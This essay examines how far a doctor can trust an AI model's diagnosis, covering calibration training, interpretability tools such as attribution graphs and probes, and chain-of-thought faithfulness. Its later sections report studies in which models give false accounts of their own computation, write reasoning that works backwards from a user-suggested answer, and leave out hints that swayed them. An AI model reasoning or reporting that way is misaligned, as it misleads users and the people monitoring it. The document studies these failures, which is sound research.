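Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used an equivalent reward on factual questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. Stating 35.8% confidence every time would have given a Brier score of about 0.230, so the model had not simply become less confident about everything.

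They also trained a model to write a marker in its reasoning whenever a step seemed unreliable. The model lost 2 points for a wrong answer without the marker and none for a wrong answer with it. Across six sets of questions, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%, which still left more than 40% without one. A marker can show a doctor which step to check, unlike a single probability at the end.

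Another variation asks for a probability both before and after the reasoning. Finlay and colleagues trained the first probability to match the share of attempts at the question that succeed, and the second to match whether the answer just given is right. For a model with 7 billion parameters, ECE on a set of mathematics problems was 52.5% lower than with the best single-probability method. The two-probability method also had the lowest ECE on science and trivia questions unlike those used in training, which is some evidence that calibration can carry over to new subjects.

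Training with a scoring rule can also improve calibration without improving discrimination. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, traced one such failure to the probabilities models state before this training begins. In three small models, fewer than 5% of answers came with a stated confidence below 50%, even among wrong answers. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model writes. If a model should state 20% on a hard question but does so once in 1,000 attempts, training has almost no chance to reward the 20%, and the model may only move from 95% to 90%.

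Wang and colleagues observed this when they trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with RLCR, a method designed to remove miscalibration. The model's ECE fell, but its AUROC did not rise. The hard–easy effect also persisted: after training, the model's success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while its average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower.

To fix this, they first teach the model a wider range of probabilities. They sample 50 answers to each question and calculate the share that are right. Each answer's label is the average of that share and the answer's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 60% of the answers to a question are right, the right ones get a label of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. These labels still average 0.6, but they separate right answers from wrong ones. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples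 at each level of confidence, and it learns the reasoning only from the right answers. On 16 benchmarks, this first stage improved both calibration and discrimination for five methods of reinforcement learning and left accuracy about the same.

All these methods need many questions whose answers a program can check, which is why so many of the studies use mathematics and trivia. A hospital would still have to use its own diagnoses to test a model trained this way.

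### Forecasting as a test

Calibration tests are less informative when a model has already seen the answers. It may state 99% confidence in those answers and be right, but its confidence on new questions could be far less accurate. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the models they tested may have learned from the life tables behind LifeEval. ConfidenceBench's questions are private, but the books they ask about may still have been in the training data.

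Questions about the future avoid this problem, because nobody can have published the answer when the model states its probability. Testers need to record that probability before the event. If they ask about last month's election and the model can search the web, it may find a report of the result.

Two models' forecasting scores are comparable only if both answered the same questions, because the scores depend partly on how often the events happen. A forecaster who knows only the base rate, and always states it, gets a Brier score of 0.09 if the events happen 10% of the time and 0.25 if they happen half the time. A hundred questions about one election are also a much weaker test than a hundred about unrelated events, because a single surprise could make most of the forecasts wrong.

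The hospital can run this kind of test on its own patients. Whenever a doctor orders a urine test, staff can record the model's stated probability before the laboratory reports, so the model can't have seen the result. Collecting enough cases would take time, because even if a model is calibrated, the share of correct answers among 100 it gave a 90% probability would typically differ from 90% by about three percentage points through chance alone.

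## Understanding how the answer was produced

A hospital can learn that a model is usually right, and that its stated probabilities are accurate, without learning how it reaches a diagnosis. Philosophers disagree about whether that missing knowledge matters.

### Trust without an explanation

Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that the kinds of trust appropriate to AI don't require an explanation of how a system works. He says some kinds of trust between people do require some understanding of why the other person acts as they do, and in a radio interview, ABC's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), he gives the example of trusting someone to look after his cat out of goodwill. He thinks it is a mistake to trust AI systems in this way because current ones don't have minds capable of goodwill.

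The kinds of trust he considers suitable for AI are less demanding. One is an unquestioning attitude, which means relying on a system without constantly wondering whether one should. Another is giving a system authority over decisions one would normally make oneself. Researchers can find out whether a diagnostic system deserves such trust without looking inside it, by comparing its outputs with the illnesses patients turn out to have, in several countries if necessary.

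He also imagines someone who finds an alien device in a field and learns over time that it is very good at recommending recipes she likes. He thinks she can reasonably rely on it even if nobody could in principle explain how it works, though an explanation would make relying on it easier.

Ning Fan replied that an AI system must be explainable to be an appropriate object of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends Baron's case for trusting unexplainable systems on good inductive evidence, arguing that it is stronger than Fan allows. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, had already gone further than Baron, claiming that being able to interpret a system is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while interacting with it as a black box is both.

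If the dispute is about reliance, the question is whether understanding how a system works can provide a reason to rely on it that evidence of success can't. Baron seems right about the alien device as long as its owner keeps making the same kind of request. But suppose she has only asked it for dinners she would enjoy, and now asks what to cook for a guest with a severe nut allergy. Her experience gives her little reason to rely on the answer, but knowing how the device chose ingredients might give her more.

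### The reintroduction argument

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that nobody can decide whether to trust a model's answer without asking what the model understands. Their main example is also a doctor with a puzzling case. They call this the reintroduction argument because people who refuse to speak of AI "understanding" end up reintroducing the idea under another name.

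1. A doctor who receives a diagnosis from a model needs to separate answers that deserve trust from answers that don't.
2. A mathematical description of the model doesn't help. It describes numbers passing through layers to give probabilities for the next token, and this is equally true of a correct diagnosis and an absurd one.
3. A track record doesn't help enough with a new case. A model can score 95% on a benchmark by using shortcuts, and to pick out relevantly similar past cases, the doctor would have to know the causes of the illness she is asking about.
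4. Only something that persists in the model from one case to the next can support trust in its answer to a new one, so she must ask about the process that produced the answer.
5. The properties that would make this process trustworthy are the ones philosophers use to define understanding.
6. The doctor is therefore asking what the model understands, whether or not she uses the word.

The fifth step draws on four accounts of understanding. In one, understanding a disease means knowing what it depends on, well enough to say what would happen if a cause were removed. In the others, understanding means being able to handle new cases, seeing how related facts fit together, or finding a general rule behind many examples. A doctor judging whether a model's diagnosis deserves trust might reasonably ask about any of these.

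The fourth step is harder to accept. If a model will be right about new cases, something in it must explain why, but the doctor can have evidence that such a thing exists without knowing what it is. She can also test for several of the properties in the fifth step without looking inside the model. For instance, she can change an irrelevant detail in her description to see whether the diagnosis stays the same, or change an important one to see whether the diagnosis changes. Queloz and Beckmann accept such tests as evidence, but not as conclusive evidence.

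### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered, in 1971, how it reduces pain and inflammation. The drug must have had some consistent effect on the body, or it wouldn't have kept working, but doctors could reasonably expect it to help their next patient without knowing what that effect was. If the reintroduction argument implied that they needed to know, it would be wrong.

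For other drugs, knowing the mechanism still matters. Barbiturates, a class of sedatives, can trigger attacks in people with acute porphyria. The disease is so rare that a trial with a thousand ordinary patients would probably include nobody who has it, so a good average result would be no guide to the risk for people with porphyria. Pharmacologists know that barbiturates increase the liver's demand for haem, which these patients have difficulty making. They can predict that other drugs with the same effect may also be dangerous for them, before anyone has been harmed.

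A language model is also less uniform than a drug such as aspirin, which has much the same chemical action in most people. The model may use one procedure for common illnesses and another for rare ones. If so, good results on common illnesses provide little evidence about how it handles rare ones. A doctor with an unusual patient therefore has more to gain from knowing how the model works than a hospital choosing a model for routine use.

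### Features, steering and attribution graphs

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer reads a shared list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its results to it. If the list had only two numbers, each state of the model would be a point on a sheet of paper. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but the geometry is similar. Researchers have found that certain directions in this space represent recognisable content, and they call these directions features.

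In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a feature in a model that was active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and for pictures of it. When they strengthened this feature, the model kept writing about the bridge. This technique, called steering, shows that a feature affects what the model writes rather than merely accompanying a topic.

Single neurons are harder to interpret, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts' directions can't all be at right angles to each other. For example, a model with only two neurons could represent three concepts by spacing their directions 120 degrees apart. A concept active at strength 1 would then also register as −0.5 on each of the other two. This interference does little harm if only a few concepts are active at once.

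Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how features led to particular answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. They used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how active features influence one another between the prompt and the output. To make one:

1. They train a second network to imitate much of the model's computation using 30 million replacement features, of which only a small fraction are active at a time.
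2. They run it on a single prompt and record the differences from the original model as "error nodes", which they can't interpret.
3. They calculate how much each active feature directly contributes to each later one. If a pregnancy feature has a strength of 2, say, and each unit adds 1.5 to a later feature, its contribution is 3.
4. They remove the less important features and connections, then group features with related meanings by hand.
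5. They suppress some of these groups in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

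### A diagnosis traced step by step

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a medical answer. They described to the model a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. They asked the model which one other symptom a doctor should ask about.

The model's most likely answer was visual disturbances, and its second choice was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that involves high blood pressure. The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, so the model could have reached these answers in two ways. It might have learned that words like those in the prompt often appear near "visual disturbances", or it might have represented the disease internally and used that representation to find further symptoms.

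The graph supported the second explanation. Features for the patient's condition activated features for preeclampsia, with pregnancy contributing most, then blood pressure. The same patient features also activated features for an alternative diagnosis, disorders of the bile ducts and gallbladder. The preeclampsia features then activated features for other signs of the disease, including the two the model suggested.

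To test this, the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model. The features for preeclampsia's symptoms became inactive, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the rival diagnosis. If the model had simply associated the words of the prompt with "visual disturbances", suppressing the preeclampsia features should have made little difference.

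The experiment is good evidence of how the model produced this answer, but weaker evidence that its next diagnosis will be right. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the case had textbook symptoms and an obvious leading diagnosis. They warn against concluding that interpretability tools are advanced enough for people to trust medical answers without an expert.

The researchers' other cases were less clear. When they described a man with tiredness, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain, which is sensible because the answer helps distinguish heart failure from an acute problem with the heart's blood supply. But the man's symptoms gave only weak input to the features for the acute problem, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had compared the two diagnoses. More generally, they found that the model used many rules of thumb in parallel,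 some more medically sound than others.

A trace also can't supply evidence that was missing from the prompt. If the doctor's description fits both lead poisoning and porphyria, seeing how the model reached "porphyria" won't show which illness her patient has.

### Why a trace needs outside knowledge

Durán objects that a justification based on an algorithm's inner workings is circular, because it defends an output by pointing to the functions that produced it. Suppose Wu and Zhang's network had labelled a man "criminal" because of the curve of his mouth. Knowing this would explain the label without giving any reason to think the man was a criminal.

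The preeclampsia trace is different because doctors can compare it with something they know independently of the model, that high blood pressure in pregnancy is a sign of the disease. Durán acknowledges that explanations might help similarly by showing whether an algorithm used anything experts consider relevant. His objection therefore shows only that a trace isn't enough by itself.

A trace is therefore less useful to someone who knows little about the subject. A doctor who has never seen porphyria could look up whether each step made sense, but a patient might find a bad sequence of steps as convincing as a good one. If a model found a previously unknown medical connection, even a specialist would have nothing to compare it with.

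### Features that signal a familiar name

Some features are directly relevant to whether a model is making something up. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name is not well known, and the model replied that it couldn't find a definite record of him. Without the usual chat formatting, which makes a model behave as an assistant, it had continued the sentence with "pickleball".

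The researchers found "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in conversations with users. Features for a known person or a known answer suppress them. When asked about Michael Jordan, the model activated these "known" features and answered "basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known" features in a question about Michael Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport.

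The same mechanism helped explain why the model credited Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with a famous paper that other people wrote. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, probably because the model recognised his name even though it couldn't identify one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

A developer might be able to use such features to warn users about invented references. But a model can't necessarily answer a question just because it contains a familiar name. "Porphyria" could activate the "known" features because it appears in many medical texts, even if the model had learned nothing about a patient's reaction to a particular drug. The experiments also didn't fully explain the mechanism. Activating the features for unknown names wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer the question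 about Jordan, and many interventions had to be very strong to have an effect.

### Probes for truth

Researchers have also looked for signs of truth inside models, using simple classifiers called probes. They run a model on many sentences that they have labelled true or false, and record its internal numbers for each one. They then look for a weighted sum of those numbers that is high for true sentences and low for false ones. Even if the probe also works on new sentences, that does not prove it has found what the model treats as true.

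A probe that separates true sentences from false ones may be detecting something other than truth. True sentences may be more familiar, for example, and the probe could pick up familiarity instead. A probe that tracked truth should give "Paris is not in France" a low score if it gives "Paris is in France" a high one. In 2023 Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes trained on ordinary statements could fail on negated versions of them.

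A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use, just as people can read a tree's age from its rings although the tree doesn't use that information. Queloz and Beckmann cite philosophers who argue that a feature counts as a representation only if it affects the output in the right way. To show that a truth probe has found a representation in this sense, researchers would have to change the activity it measures and see whether the model's answers changed accordingly.

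Even then, the model might not have a single belief for the probe to find. One mechanism could favour porphyria while another favoured lead poisoning, and the probe might detect only one of them. The model's beliefs could also be false, so a doctor who knew that it believed its diagnosis would still need to know whether its beliefs about such cases are usually correct.

A probe can still be useful. If a hospital found that diagnoses with high probe scores were right more often than those with low scores, a high score on a new diagnosis would be some evidence that it was right. That evidence would come from the scores' track record, so the hospital would not need to decide whether the probe measured belief.

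### Actors' names and a map of Manhattan

A model can give the right answer for a bad reason. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment in which Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to label film reviews as positive or negative. The model did this reliably, but its training data linked certain actors with good or bad reviews. The researchers found that parts of the model used an actor's name to influence the label before the model had processed the whole review. Replacing the name with one linked to the opposite kind of review often reversed the label.

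Anyone could have tried this swap without looking inside the model, but they would have had to suspect the names first. Looking inside can therefore help people choose which outside tests to run. For example, if most reports of porphyria in a model's training text described young women with unexplained pain, the model might learn to suggest porphyria for any such patient. The 34-year-old woman would get the right diagnosis, but a 60-year-old man with the same disease might not. If a trace showed that age and sex contributed far more than the arm weakness, the doctor would know to describe the case again with the age and sex changed.

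Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on taxi journeys in Manhattan to predict the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. Its turns were almost always legal, but some of its routes implied impossible streets, such as one labelled north-west that ran east. It also did much worse when the researchers forced the taxi to turn away from its destination three-quarters of the time. They concluded that the model was far from recovering the city's true street map.

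In 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside the same model and found an accurate map of Manhattan. The model's errors came from how it tracked the taxi's position on that map. It located the taxi correctly on journeys like those in training, but represented the position too weakly on detours or on journeys twice as long as any in training. Noise then built up until the representation of the wrong intersection became active, and the model made an illegal turn.

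The discovery doesn't make the model any more reliable on those longer, unusual routes, but it helps explain which journeys will go wrong and gives developers a more specific fault to repair. Two of the three researchers also developed the theory that the case illustrates, so a check by an independent group would strengthen the result.

### Four conditions for trust

Queloz and Beckmann use such cases to work out what must be true inside a model for its answer to deserve trust. They call a set of features, connections and circuits "sound" if it matches the relevant structure of a subject closely enough that a model using it properly would usually be right. Soundness comes in degrees and applies only to a stated task and range of cases. For the doctor's question, soundness would require connections that reflect how porphyria relates to its causes, symptoms and tests.

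They place four conditions on the sound circuitry.

| Condition | What goes wrong if it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The model has nothing sound to use | A model that never learned which symptoms porphyria causes |
| Recruited | Sound circuitry exists but stays inactive | Arithmetic rules in Llama 3 that apply only to certain ranges of numbers |
| Recruited correctly | It is active but misapplied to the case | The taxi model on long journeys |
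| In control | Less reliable mechanisms outweigh it | A circuit for logic that loses out to the implausibility of the premises |

In the last example, researchers found a circuit in a model that correctly judged arguments by their form, but mechanisms that responded to content interfered with it. The model was therefore less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations; all vegetations are institutions; so some apples are institutions" than an argument with the same kind of logic and sensible premises.

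A doctor who sees a wrong answer usually can't tell which condition failed, but the difference matters to developers. A model without sound circuitry needs more training, while a smaller change may be enough if the circuitry is already there. Rai and colleagues raised accuracy at matching brackets from about zero to nearly 100% by amplifying the reliable mechanisms. Venhoff and colleagues (2026) closed most of the gap between a base model and one fully trained to reason by nudging the base model towards moves such as planning, checking and backtracking at the right moments.

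Queloz and Beckmann also distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from the model's hold on it. Depth is how accurate and general the sound circuitry is, and hold is how reliably the model uses it. The taxi model had a deep understanding but a weak hold on it during unusual journeys. A model with a shallow understanding and a firm hold could have an equally patchy record, so success rates alone may not distinguish the two cases.

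Their theory still depends on reliability, however, because it defines sound circuitry partly by how reliably it would give correct answers. Researchers therefore need evidence of correctness to show that a circuit is sound. Durán could accept the discovery of a sound circuit as another indicator that an algorithm is reliable. This indicator is especially valuable because it may support predictions about cases nobody has tested.

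How far those predictions extend depends on how general the circuit is. The preeclampsia connections concern one disease, but Feucht and colleagues (2026) found a much more general circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. The model uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary addition and for adding months, weekdays and hours. To work out what month comes eight months after June, it adds 8 and 6 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February.

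The circuit represents numbers as positions on several circles. On a circle with five positions, 14 falls in the same place as 4, 9 and 19, but on a circle with twenty positions each has its own place. This procedure doesn't depend on memorised sums, so if the model uses it, there is some reason to expect correct answers to new ones. Medicine has fewer rules this general, so a sound circuit for preeclampsia is little evidence that the model also has one for porphyria.

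### Several circuits for one job

Even a well-understood circuit may not be the one that produces the next answer. Chen and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could perform a task with all the others blocked. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. Over twenty searches, they found several circuits that could each perform the task and shared few connections. Three connections at first seemed essential, but when the researchers excluded any one of them, they found another circuit that worked.

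Queloz and Beckmann call this arrangement polyphony, a musical term for several independent voices. When one sound circuit is inactive, another may have taken over, so the inactivity doesn't show that the model has stopped using sound circuitry. Nor is an answer necessarily wrong because a crude rule of thumb contributed to it. A rough estimate of a sum and a rule for its last digit are each inadequate alone, but together they can determine the exact answer.

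Polyphony also complicates suppression tests. When researchers suppressed one of the components that GPT-2 uses to predict which name completes a sentence, components in later layers compensated. An unchanged output therefore doesn't show that the suppressed component had no role. The preeclampsia test avoids this problem because the answer changed.

An alternative circuit may be less sound than the one researchers studied. Suppose researchers showed that a model had diagnosed twenty patients with porphyria using a medically sensible method. It might still diagnose the twenty-first from her age and sex alone. The hospital would need either a trace of how the model produced that diagnosis or evidence of how often it uses a sound method for patients like her.

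### What the traces leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, which they acknowledge are a biased sample. The preeclampsia case therefore shows that a model can produce a diagnosis by a sensible route, but not how often it does.

The graphs also describe an imitation of the model, and researchers record its differences from the original as error nodes, which they can't interpret. If much of an answer's support passes through error nodes, they could hide an important shortcut. Nor does the imitation explain attention, the process that moves information between parts of the text. It copies the original model's attention patterns for each prompt, so a graph can show that information about blood pressure reached a later word without showing why the model attended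 to it.

Suppression tests on the original model help, but the method guarantees some of their agreement with the graphs because the researchers hold features at fixed values in the early stages of the computation. They regard changes in the model's final output as the most important evidence.

People also have to decide what the features mean. Researchers use "the preeclampsia feature" to refer to a group of features, including ones for the word itself, the disease's symptoms and general discussions of the disease. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they ran the suppression tests, which made it harder to adjust them to fit the results. They still describe their simplified diagrams as subjective and say the diagrams capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

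Long answers are also hard to explain this way, because each medical graph explains the choice of only one token, such as "neck" in "neck stiffness". A doctor would need many graphs to follow all of a 300-token answer, and an expert would have to interpret each one.

### Larger models

Most of the circuits described above come from models much smaller than the leading ones of 2026. Queloz and Beckmann consider two reasons why the results might not carry over to larger models: they have more room to memorise their training text, and they are too complex for anyone to reverse-engineer in full.

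Queloz and Beckmann think the first worry is overstated, since evidence suggests that larger models generalise at least as well as smaller ones. One proposed explanation is that extra capacity lets a model keep circuitry for rare tasks, while a smaller model's capacity goes mainly to common ones. If so, a larger model might be more likely to have learned a sound way to diagnose porphyria. But they acknowledge that a model better able to form such circuitry may not form it or use it.

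The second worry is more serious. Queloz and Beckmann reply that researchers don't have to reconstruct a whole model to learn how it performs one kind of task. They can look for the relevant information in its internal states, see whether it is active in the right cases, and test whether changing it changes the output. Developers increasingly report such work in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Queloz and Beckmann think system cards might one day certify that sound circuitry governs a model's answers on particular tasks.

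Such a certificate would be more useful if outsiders could check it, because a developer has an interest in reporting favourable results. Checking it is difficult when the developer keeps the model's weights on its own servers. The doctor would also need it to cover rare metabolic diseases and the version of the model her hospital uses.

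## The reasons a model gives for its own answer

Most users never see a trace of a model's circuits, only the explanation the model writes. The doctor's model might add that porphyria can damage the nerves serving the gut and the arms. Such damage would explain both the pain and the weakness, and it would not show on the scan.

She could treat this explanation as an argument and check it in a textbook, treat it as a report of what led the model to its answer, or take it as a sign that the model is competent, as she might if a junior colleague explained the disease well. An explanation that serves one of these purposes may not serve the others.

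### How a model explained a sum

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. Their attribution graph showed two processes running in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

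They then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This is the method taught in schools, but the graph shows a different one.

The explanation is a sound argument that the sum is 95, because anyone can follow the steps and confirm it. It is a false report of how the model got its answer, but that doesn't affect the argument, which depends only on the arithmetic.

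Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add separately, through changes to its weights that make its sums come out right. The explanation is therefore also poor evidence of competence. A person who can carry the one can add numbers of any length, but a model that describes carrying may be using a method that works only for short numbers.

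### A rhyme rule stated and broken

Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give an example in which the model's answer was wrong as well. They asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme. It correctly said that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when completing a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked whether "out" and "soft" rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't.

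The models in the study defined concepts almost perfectly but struggled to apply them. Mancoridis and colleagues call this an illusion of understanding, like the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Queloz and Beckmann object that it was not entirely an illusion, because GPT-4o could state the rule and spot the mistake.

Either way, the doctor shouldn't infer much from a good account of porphyria. A model that can list the symptoms may still fail to recognise the disease in a patient. By contrast, Queloz and Beckmann point out that when people can explain a task, that is fair evidence that they can do it, because the principles they cite usually guide what they do.

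### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its sum after giving the answer, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, which makes it a more plausible account of how the model reached the answer. Many researchers treat it as such an account. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought regarded them as a way to make models interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 16 out of 42. The paper argues that this confidence is misplaced.

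A model can write its reasoning to fit an answer it already has. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning led to the new one. With an easier calculation, the square root of 64, the model got 8 whatever answer they suggested.

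Boppana and colleagues, cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), found that models often keep writing out their reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its answer. Researchers usually can't observe the real reasons, so they introduce one by adding a hint to a question. If the model answers differently with the hint than without it, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

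Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In some prompts, the position of the correct answer followed a pattern across the worked examples, and in others, someone suggested an answer. These features swayed the models, but their explanations didn't mention them. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay critical of how people use such results, explains that if the answer changes while the reasoning stays roughly the same, the reasoning can't be the only route from question to answer.

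Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They used multiple-choice questions and six types of hint:

- the opinion of a supposed expert
- an answer the model had supposedly given before
- a visual pattern that marked one option
- an answer hidden in data attached to the question
- computer code that supposedly graded the answers
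- an answer that someone had supposedly obtained without authorisation.

When a hint changed the answer, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought only 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's only 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so length was not evidence that an explanation was complete.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 downloadable reasoning models. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the share of these in which the model mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models mentioned hints involving unauthorised access most often (79.4%), and were much less likely to mention a professor's opinion (53.9%) or their own supposed earlier answer (35.5%). This should concern a doctor who includes her own suspicion in her question, because her suspicion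 is more like the professor's opinion than like an answer obtained through unauthorised access.

The percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint 39% of the time in Chen and colleagues' study, 74.8% in Young's, and 59% in Chua and Evans's *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his scoring was more lenient, and the model may have been a later version. In his own data, a different scoring method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for hints that gave a professor's opinion from 53.9% to 97.3%.

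Comparisons within one study are safer. Chua and Evans found that R1 described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without training in reasoning.

Young also searched for words that referred to the hint, such as "professor", and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final replies. He takes this as a sign that models suppress the information. Suppression may not explain the whole gap, because final replies are usually shorter and a keyword search is crude. Still, a user who reads only the final reply is much less likely to learn about the hint.

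### Whether leaving out a hint is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's computation involves many processes running in parallel, so any short account of it must leave something out. A doctor who explains a diagnosis in three sentences leaves out most of what influenced her, but what she says may still be true.

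They ran the hint test on three small models from Meta and Google, and at least 80% of the explanations counted as unfaithful by that test. They then applied other tests to the same explanations, including one that replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots to see whether the answer changed. For Llama 3.2 3B with the professor hint, the answer changed in roughly 20–40% of cases, so the reasoning had influenced it even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor. The other two models mostly had lower rates.

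A hint can influence a model's answer through its reasoning without being mentioned there. A professor's stated preference for option C may lead the model to write an argument for C, which then leads it to answer C. But someone reading the argument can't tell that the model would have argued for B if the professor had preferred B. The reader needs to know this to judge how much the model's agreement adds to the professor's opinion.

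Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many replies to each question. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one of 16 replies mentioned the professor was close to 90%, which they take as evidence that many omissions come from limited space. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a model that mentioned the professor in just 13% of its replies would have an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16, and a user normally reads one reply. For two other types of hint, extra samples made little difference, and they accept that this looks like genuine unfaithfulness.

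### Reasoning too long to do silently

Another reply is that the hints were too easy. A model can take in "the answer is A" during a single pass through its layers, the computation that produces one token, so it doesn't need to write anything about the hint. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google argued in 2025 that when following a hint takes more computation than one pass allows, the model has to work out the hint in its chain of thought, so the work appears in the text.

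METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested this idea by giving models mathematics problems they couldn't solve by themselves, along with clues of varying difficulty. One clue was an email exchange in which the answer was four more than the solution to a brainteaser. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

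METR counted a text as faithful if it did either of these things. A model could therefore give a false source for its numbers and still pass, as long as it showed the calculation. This rule is reasonable for METR's purpose of detecting what a model is doing, but it is too lenient for a reader who wants to know where the answer came from. When METR required models to mention the clue, they often failed, even with complex clues. METR also had to use an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and it acknowledges that this prompt may have made them mention the clues more often.

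Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven newer models on science questions that each model could usually answer. They measured how often each model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then subtracted how often it chose that answer when there was no hint. With simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was highest for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With hints that required calculation, GPT-5.5's difference fell to 5 points, and most models' fell close to zero. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the harder hints, but it almost always mentioned them.

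The experiment can't show whether models ignored the harder hints because they couldn't work them out or because reasoning at length made them less likely to follow them. It also shows that the limit on silent computation differs between models. Written reasoning greatly improved most models' accuracy at multiplying large numbers, but raised Opus 4.8's by at most 12 percentage points. As models can do more in a single pass, the argument will cover fewer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning text is less informative for monitoring than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's.

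The argument is most useful to the doctor when an answer requires many steps, such as a drug dose that depends on weight, age and kidney function. It is less useful for a diagnosis a model can recognise at once, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it represented preeclampsia internally before writing anything. A patient's sex or a doctor's stated suspicion can also sway an answer without any calculation. A chain of thought can therefore most easily leave out the influences she would want to know about.

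### Testing reasons without planted hints

Hint tests show how a model treats one artificial influence. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions by checking whether a model's answers contradicted each other. A model might answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", with different reasoning each time. At least one of the answers is wrong, and the change in reasoning suggests that the model produced its reasons to fit the answer yes.

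*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations by changing the question and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. If the model wrote that the arm weakness was decisive, the doctor can do a simple version of this test by leaving the weakness out and asking again several times. If the model usually switches to another disease, the weakness mattered. If it keeps answering porphyria, the weakness wasn't necessary, though it may still have contributed, since the other symptoms might have been enough by themselves.

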